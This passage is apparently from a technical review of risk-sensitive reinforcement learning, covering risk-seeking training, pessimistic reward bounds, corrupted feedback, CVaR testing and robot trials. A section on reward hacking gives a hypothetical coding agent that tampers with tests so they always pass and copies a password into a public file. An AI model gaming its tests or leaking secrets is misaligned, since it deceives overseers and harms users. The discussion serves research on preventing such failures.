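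In a test with 100 possible actions, Jiang and colleagues started the policy near an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. Ordinary training stayed at 0.6, and training with β of at least 4 reached 1, though a very large β slows learning. They also prove that an ordinary update can make the best action less likely, because a common action that is slightly better than average can gain so much probability that a rare, excellent one loses some.

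They then trained five language models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on six sets of maths problems. Pass@k was consistently higher than with GRPO, and pass@1 was at least as high, but two of the models still did no better than their base models at high k.

This works because a wrong attempt at a maths problem wastes only computing time, and a checker can pick out a correct attempt. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much choosing among samples changes the best policy. In its example, one user wants an answer near 0 and another wants one near 1. A model that gives a single answer should always give 0.5, but if each user can pick from several samples, the model should spread its answers towards 0 and 1.

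An agent that acts on a real system can't discard its failures. If a method works 10% of the time, sixteen attempts give an 81% chance of at least one success but also about 14 failures on average, and on a live database every failure takes effect. Risk-seeking training therefore belongs in a sandbox that the engineer can reset. The resulting policy may still favor actions that rarely succeed, so it would probably need further training to avoid damage before it gets access to important systems.

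### Lower bounds on a learned reward

Risk-seeking is also dangerous when the score comes from a reward model, because the exponential gives extra weight to any answer that the reward model overrates. Even ordinary training tends to find such answers, which raises the score without improving real quality. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

A common guard against reward over-optimization is to train several reward models and trust their scores less where they disagree. Some methods use the lowest score, and others use the average minus a multiple of the variance. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains that the lowest score is safe as long as at least one reward model doesn't overestimate the answer's quality.

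*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) derives both rules from the entropic risk of the reward models' scores for one answer, with β = 1/c. A large c gives the plain average, and a c near 0 gives the lowest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the entropic value is exactly the average minus the variance divided by 2c. Suppose eight reward models score an answer 8 and two score it 1, for an average of 6.6. At c = 0.5, the entropic value is 1.8, but the variance rule gives −2.1, which is below every individual score.

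Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, since a handful of reward models is too few to estimate the shape of the distribution. With five, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. They set c equal to the weight of the KL penalty for simplicity, but acknowledge that the two can differ. The paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show which rule trains better models.

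None of these rules is an LCB in the strict sense, because none comes with an error probability δ. Reward models trained on similar data can also make the same mistake. If all of them overrate long answers, their scores agree and the penalty disappears, even though the scores are too high. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) comes closer to a real bound by deriving an LCB on the learned reward. It then selects the answer with the highest LCB from N samples, though the bound holds only approximately unless there are many comparisons.

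Other work builds the pessimism into training. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the policy learns to produce high-scoring answers while the reward model learns to lower those scores and still fit the human comparisons. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) uses a method that trains directly on preferences. Each trained policy implies its own reward, and the method takes the lowest of several estimates.

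### When some of the feedback is false

Human comparisons can also be wrong on purpose. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study an agent that maximises static CVaR while an adversary flips up to C of its K comparison labels. Each episode's trajectory gets one comparison with a fixed reference. If the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, the regret is at most about

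d √(K/α) + dC/α

leaving out logarithms, smaller terms and a factor for how informative the comparisons are. At α = 0.05, honest noise costs about 4.5 times as much as it does for an agent that maximises the average, and each flipped label costs 20 times as much. CVaR can multiply the importance of a single trajectory by 1/α, and an adversary can aim at the trajectories where that happens. Honest errors fall on all trajectories, and the multipliers average 1.

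Ni and Lai's algorithm gives less weight to a comparison when it concerns features that the agent has little information about, where one false label could do the most harm. It sets the weight before receiving the label. In a small simulation with nine possible controllers, 20 flipped labels and 6,000 episodes, the weighting cut regret from about 5,400 to about 2,650. An agent that ignored the corruption sometimes had even lower regret, but with 80 flipped labels its confidence set did not contain the true reward in any of the ten trials. Ni and Lai didn't test a language model, and the algorithm requires an upper limit on C as an input.

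### Harms that the score misses

All these objectives depend on the measured score. Suppose a coding agent passes every test but also copies a password into a public file. If the score is based only on the tests, the session gets full marks and never appears in the lower tail, whatever α is.

CVaR can even strengthen the incentive to cheat. Suppose honest work passes the tests 70% of the time, while tampering with them always passes. Tampering raises the average score from 0.7 to 1, but it raises the CVaR at α = 0.3 from 0 to 1. Optimizing CVaR protects against a harm only if the harm lowers the score, so a designer has to check this before choosing α.

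None of the papers discussed here documents a leading AI laboratory using CVaR, a risk-seeking objective or a lower bound on reward to train a released model. Jiang and colleagues come closest. They did their research at ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of TikTok's owner, but tested their method on open models from other developers. Laboratories publish few details of their training objectives, so some may use these methods without saying so.

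## Testing whether a trained policy is risk-averse

Training on CVaR does not guarantee a cautious policy. In the experiments described above, some CVaR-trained agents had worse returns in the lower tail than a risk-neutral agent, and others avoided losses by never attempting the task. A tester therefore has to run the trained policy many times and examine its returns.

### A test procedure

Before the test, the tester should fix the risk level α, the number of episodes and the definition of failure. Otherwise it is too easy to report whichever α makes the new policy look best.

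The test episodes must be separate from those used to select the policy. Greenberg and colleagues ran validation episodes every ten updates and kept the version of each policy with the best validation score. Training in their maze lasted 250 updates, so they chose among 25 versions. Picking the best of 25 equally good versions inflates the winning score by about two standard errors on average.

The tester then reports both the mean and CVaR for the new policy, a risk-neutral policy with the same training budget, and a policy that does nothing. Mead and colleagues argue that any task worth solving with risk-averse training should have a policy that beats doing nothing.

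An operator who will run one particular policy only needs to test that policy, but a researcher comparing algorithms needs to train each one several times and report every run. Suppose nine runs produce policies with a CVaR of 4 and a tenth produces a policy with a CVaR of −45. The median is 4, but the average is −0.9. Leaving out a run like the tenth, as the return-capping study did with two baseline runs in its main plot, hides how often training fails.

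### Reading mean against CVaR

A plot of these results has one point per policy, with the mean on the horizontal axis and CVaR on the vertical axis. The policies may come from training at different risk levels, but the tester must measure them all at the same level, because any policy's CVaR falls or stays the same as the test level falls. CVaR is never above the mean, so every point is on or below the diagonal. Suppose a test at α = 0.1 gives these results:

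| Policy | Mean | CVaR(0.1) | Episodes with the task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 4.5 | −45 | 95% |
| Trained at α = 0.5 | 4.3 | −5 | 97% |
| Trained at α = 0.1 | 4.0 | 3 | 98% |
| Trained at α = 0.01 | 0.3 | −0.5 | 4% |
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Over the first three rows the points move left and up, which is the trade-off that risk-averse training should produce. The first step lowers mean return by 0.2 and raises CVaR by 40, while the second lowers mean return by 0.3 and raises CVaR by only 8. The policy trained at α = 0.01 is worse on both measures than the one trained at α = 0.1, and its CVaR is below that of doing nothing.

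If increasing risk aversion appears to raise the mean return as well as the CVaR, the risk-neutral policy may need more training, or the test conditions may differ from the training conditions.

The plot can't always separate useful caution from avoidance, because doing nothing sometimes has the highest CVaR. An agent that maximises CVaR is then right to do nothing, and the engineer has to reconsider the reward or the risk level. Counting completed tasks, failed attempts and refusals separately helps distinguish the two. Caution is useful if it reduces failed attempts while the agent still completes the tasks it can do.

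Groom, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Manipulation*, found the expected trade-off for a simulated robot arm on a wheeled base. When the robot had to pick up a cube, risk-seeking settings had a higher mean return and risk-averse settings had a higher CVaR at α = 0.2. The risk-seeking robot reached for the cube sooner, which left more time to earn reward but sometimes led to a poor grasp. This result comes from a single difficult arrangement, with the cube near the edge of the robot's reach. They examined this arrangement separately because competing rewards can hide risk-averse behaviour, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary arrangements.

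### What a thousand episodes can show

At α = 0.05, only 50 of 1,000 test episodes fall in the tail. If returns are normally distributed, the standard error of the sample CVaR is about 2.5 times that of the mean, so estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many episodes.

Rare large losses make the sample CVaR and the sample mean less precise. In 1,000 runs of policy A, whose true CVaR at α = 0.1 is −45, the sample CVaR would usually fall between −60 and −30. The sample mean would usually fall between 3 and 6, so 1,000 runs might not be enough to tell whether A's average return is above B's constant return of 4.

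A failure with probability 0.001 is absent from all 1,000 episodes with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If a tester sees no failure in n independent episodes, the 95% upper bound p on the failure rate satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because ln 20 is about 3. After 1,000 clean episodes, the failure rate could still be 0.3%. That is 6% of the tail at α = 0.05. Showing that failures occur in fewer than one episode in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes.

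These figures assume independent episodes. For their main navigation test, Groom and colleagues ran each policy 25 times in each of 32 new environments, for 800 runs per policy. If an environment either always causes a collision or never does, those runs provide only 32 independent observations. Even if no collisions occurred, up to about 9% of environments could still be dangerous, compared with 0.4% if all 800 runs were independent.

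A learned critic also has few estimates in the tail of the return distribution. Groom and colleagues used a critic with 200 quantiles, of which ten lie in the tail at α = 0.05 and two at α = 0.01. They trained CVaR policies at levels down to 0.01, but performance dropped severely at levels below 0.05. They suspect that the value estimates became too noisy. They could not train a CVaR policy for the cube task.

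A tester who knows what causes failures can observe more of them in the same number of episodes by testing under those conditions. Suppose a car fails only on ice, which is present in 1% of episodes, and its overall failure rate is 0.001. Its failure rate on ice is then 10%, so 1,000 icy episodes would contain about 100 failures. Multiplying the rate measured on ice by 1% gives the overall rate. This works only if the tester knows how common ice is and has not missed another cause of failure.

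### Estimating losses beyond the data

Extreme value theory estimates the far tail from outcomes that are bad but less extreme. Choose a low return u as a threshold and let Y = u − R be the shortfall in each episode whose return is below u. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem states that, for a wide class of distributions, these shortfalls approach a generalised Pareto distribution as the threshold moves further into the tail:

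P(Y > y) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures the size of typical shortfalls, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. Let s be the share of episodes below u divided by α. As long as ξ is below 1 and the VaR is below u,

CVaR(α) ≈ u − σ/(1 − ξ) · [ 1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ ]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 episodes return less than −10, and their shortfalls have a mean of 6.25 and a standard deviation of about 8.1. Matching these two numbers gives ξ = 0.2 and σ = 5. At α = 0.001, s is 100 and the estimated CVaR is about −63. The plain sample CVaR would be the return of the worst episode.

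The CVaR estimate depends heavily on ξ, which has a typical error of about 0.12 with 100 shortfalls. If the mean shortfall stays at 6.25, the CVaR is about −45 for ξ near 0 and −99 for ξ = 0.4. A fitted curve can therefore look precise even when the data are consistent with a wide range of tails. Matching the mean and standard deviation also never gives a ξ of 0.5 or more, so it understates the heaviest tails.

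*Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (Davar, Godin and Garrido, 2024) uses this estimate during training. The Pareto approximation is poor if the threshold is too close to the middle of the distribution, but a threshold too far out leaves few shortfalls to fit. The algorithm therefore tests how well the Pareto distribution fits at 20 thresholds, between the worst 21% and the worst 2% of outcomes. If it fits at none of them, the algorithm uses the plain sample CVaR. It then changes each policy parameter slightly and measures how the estimate changes.

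In a test problem with one parameter, 2,000 episodes and α = 0.002, the plain method based each estimate on four episodes. Fitting the tail found the best parameter faster, and its advantage was greater for heavier tails. This was an ideal case, because the simulated losses followed a generalised Pareto distribution exactly.

In the second, more realistic test, a financial institution has sold an option and must decide how much of the risk to offset by buying other, expensive options. With 1,000 simulated price paths and α = 0.001, the plain CVaR estimate depends on one path, whereas the extreme-value fit uses between 20 and 210. The extreme-value method had much smaller errors in both the policy and its estimated CVaR. Its advantage was larger with 1,000 paths than with 10,000, but neither method converged to the true optimum.

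In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extended the method to neural networks by differentiating the estimate directly. They compared it with plain CVaR training on another option-hedging problem at α = 0.001. The table gives the hedging errors (lower is better).

| Test paths | Measure | Plain CVaR | Extreme-value method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 ordinary | Mean | −1.31 | −1.31 |
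| 100,000 ordinary | Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 |
| 3,000 extreme | Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 3,000 extreme | Largest | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The extreme paths are the 0.1% where the option pays out most. The advantage on these paths also appeared at all four training-set sizes, from 50,000 to 400,000 paths. However, the paths with the largest payouts are not necessarily the worst for each hedging policy, so the gain is not a reduction in CVaR. Pérez Mendoza and Godin warn against reading it as an equal cut in overall risk. In a separate comparison over four training runs, the extreme-value method improved faster at first, but the two methods had similar CVaRs after about 20 of 50 rounds. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same theorem.

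Extrapolation works only if the rarest losses continue the pattern of the milder ones. Suppose a robot's ordinary returns are normally distributed around 10 with a standard deviation of 1, but one episode in 2,000 ends in a battery fire and a return of −100. A test of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no fire. If it contains none, a good fit to the ordinary returns would put the CVaR at α = 0.001 near 6.6, while the true value is about −47, because returns that vary with poor steps and slow turns carry no information about battery fires. A goodness-of-fit test can't detect the problem either, and Pérez Mendoza and Godin note that passing one does not prove that the tail is Pareto.

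### What a benchmark leaves out

In many standard tasks, the policy with the best mean also has the best CVaR, so researchers alter the rewards so that no single policy has both, as in the modified mazes and Lunar Lander tasks described earlier. *Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (Shi, Bai and colleagues, 2023) added large penalties for excessive tilt, joint speed and torque, but applied each with a probability of only 0.0001. This hardly changes the mean return but gives the distribution a long lower tail.

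Such changes are a fair way to test whether an algorithm can find a cautious policy when one exists, but they don't show that the original task needs one. An engineer can check whether it does by looking at the worst episodes of a risk-neutral policy in the unaltered task.

A simulator may also leave out the failure that matters, or give it the wrong probability. A wrong probability is easier to allow for. If no trajectory is more than k times as likely in the real environment as in the test, the reweighting interpretation of CVaR implies that the real CVaR at level α is at least the tested CVaR at level α/k. For example, if dangerous events might be twice as common in reality, a tester interested in α = 0.05 should look at the simulated CVaR at 0.025. This bound doesn't apply when the simulator can't produce a failure that occurs in reality, because no value of k is then large enough.

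The tail of a policy's returns, measured in one setting, can be a poor guide to its tail after a small physical change. Shi and colleagues made a simulated four-legged robot walk off a platform. From a height of 40 centimetres, their risk-averse policy landed successfully in 92.7% of runs, compared with 14.4% for ordinary PPO. At 45 centimetres, the risk-averse policy's success rate fell to 30.5%.

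### Trials on walking robots

Most of the evidence from physical robots comes from four-legged ones. Shi and colleagues also tested a real robot, but they published photographs and video of those trials without success rates.

Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained one policy for the ANYmal robot with an adjustable risk setting. They used the Wang metric, which reweights all outcomes instead of discarding the good ones. At the most cautious setting in the trials, the metric gives 44% of the weight to the worst 5% of outcomes. In simulation, their CVaR version performed worst of the variants, although they trained only one policy per variant.

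They then commanded the real robot to climb steps of two heights. The table shows the number of tries.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused | Failed | Climbed | 41 cm: refused | Failed | Climbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Risk-seeking | 0 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

(These counts follow from the published percentages, which fit eight tries per setting at 27 centimetres and seven at 41. Schneider and colleagues give the two numbers the other way round.)

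At 41 centimetres, refusing to climb was useful caution because the robot never managed the climb at any setting. The difference in refusals is also unlikely to be due to chance. At 27 centimetres, the risk-averse robot failed in four of its six attempts and the risk-seeking robot in three of eight. Caution brought no visible benefit at that height, but there were too few attempts to establish which setting is safer.

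In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) used CVaR as a constraint and tested a Unitree Go2 robot on flat ground, a ramp, and turf with soft cones hidden underneath. All policies succeeded on flat ground.

| Policy | Ramp: success | Turf: success | Flat: reward per second | Ramp: reward per second | Turf: reward per second |
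|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.31 | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| Risk-neutral | 30% | 55% | 1.35 | 1.18 | 1.09 |

The best risk level depended on the ground. At α = 0.05, the robot was the most reliable on turf but failed to climb the ramp in 30% of runs. At full speed, it sometimes stopped advancing when it met the ramp or caught a foot on a cone. Zeng and Dixit write that they ran 15 trials per case, but percentages such as 55% and 85% are possible with 20 trials and not with 15. With 20 trials, the gap between α = 0.25 and the risk-neutral policy on the ramp would arise by chance about 3% of the time, and the gap between α = 0.05 and the risk-neutral policy on turf about 8% of the time.

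The ranking changed again in eight simulated environments that differed from training. The α = 0.05 policy had nearly twice the mean and CVaR of the risk-neutral policy when the robot had drifting sensors or delayed commands. The α = 0.25 policy did best with altered friction, and the risk-neutral policy did best on a slope.

Zeng and Dixit also let the robot choose among the three policies by measuring its own reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled within about two minutes on the policy with the highest reward. On turf, it reliably ruled out the α = 0.05 policy, which had succeeded most often. They acknowledge that a robot choosing by average reward overlooks safer policies that earn less.

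Neither of these trials measured CVaR on the physical robot. With 20 runs, the tail at α = 0.05 is a single run. The manipulation study by Groom and colleagues was larger but entirely in simulation.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR is below that of the risk-neutral policy | Too few useful tail episodes in training | Count the distinct returns in each batch's tail; try a larger batch or a higher α |
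| Mean and CVaR are both close to those of doing nothing | The agent avoids the task | Count completions, failed attempts and refusals |
| Mean and CVaR are both above those of the risk-neutral policy | Undertrained comparison policy, or different test conditions | Train the comparison policy for longer; test both in the training environment |
| The test contains no failures | A safe policy, or too few episodes | Compute 3/n from the number of independent episodes |
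| Validation scores are well above test scores | Selection of a lucky version | Run the chosen version on more fresh episodes |
| One training run is far worse than the others | Unreliable training | Report every run and add more |
| Performance collapses at the lowest risk levels | Noisy tail estimates in the critic | Multiply its number of quantiles by α |
| The extreme-value estimate changes greatly with the threshold | Poor fit, or a mixture of failure types | Plot the estimate against the threshold; examine each failure type separately |
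| Caution helps only in an altered benchmark | The original task has no such trade-off | Inspect the risk-neutral policy's worst episodes in the original task |
| The tail is good in simulation but not on the robot | A missing failure or changed conditions | Reproduce each real failure in the simulator, then test again |
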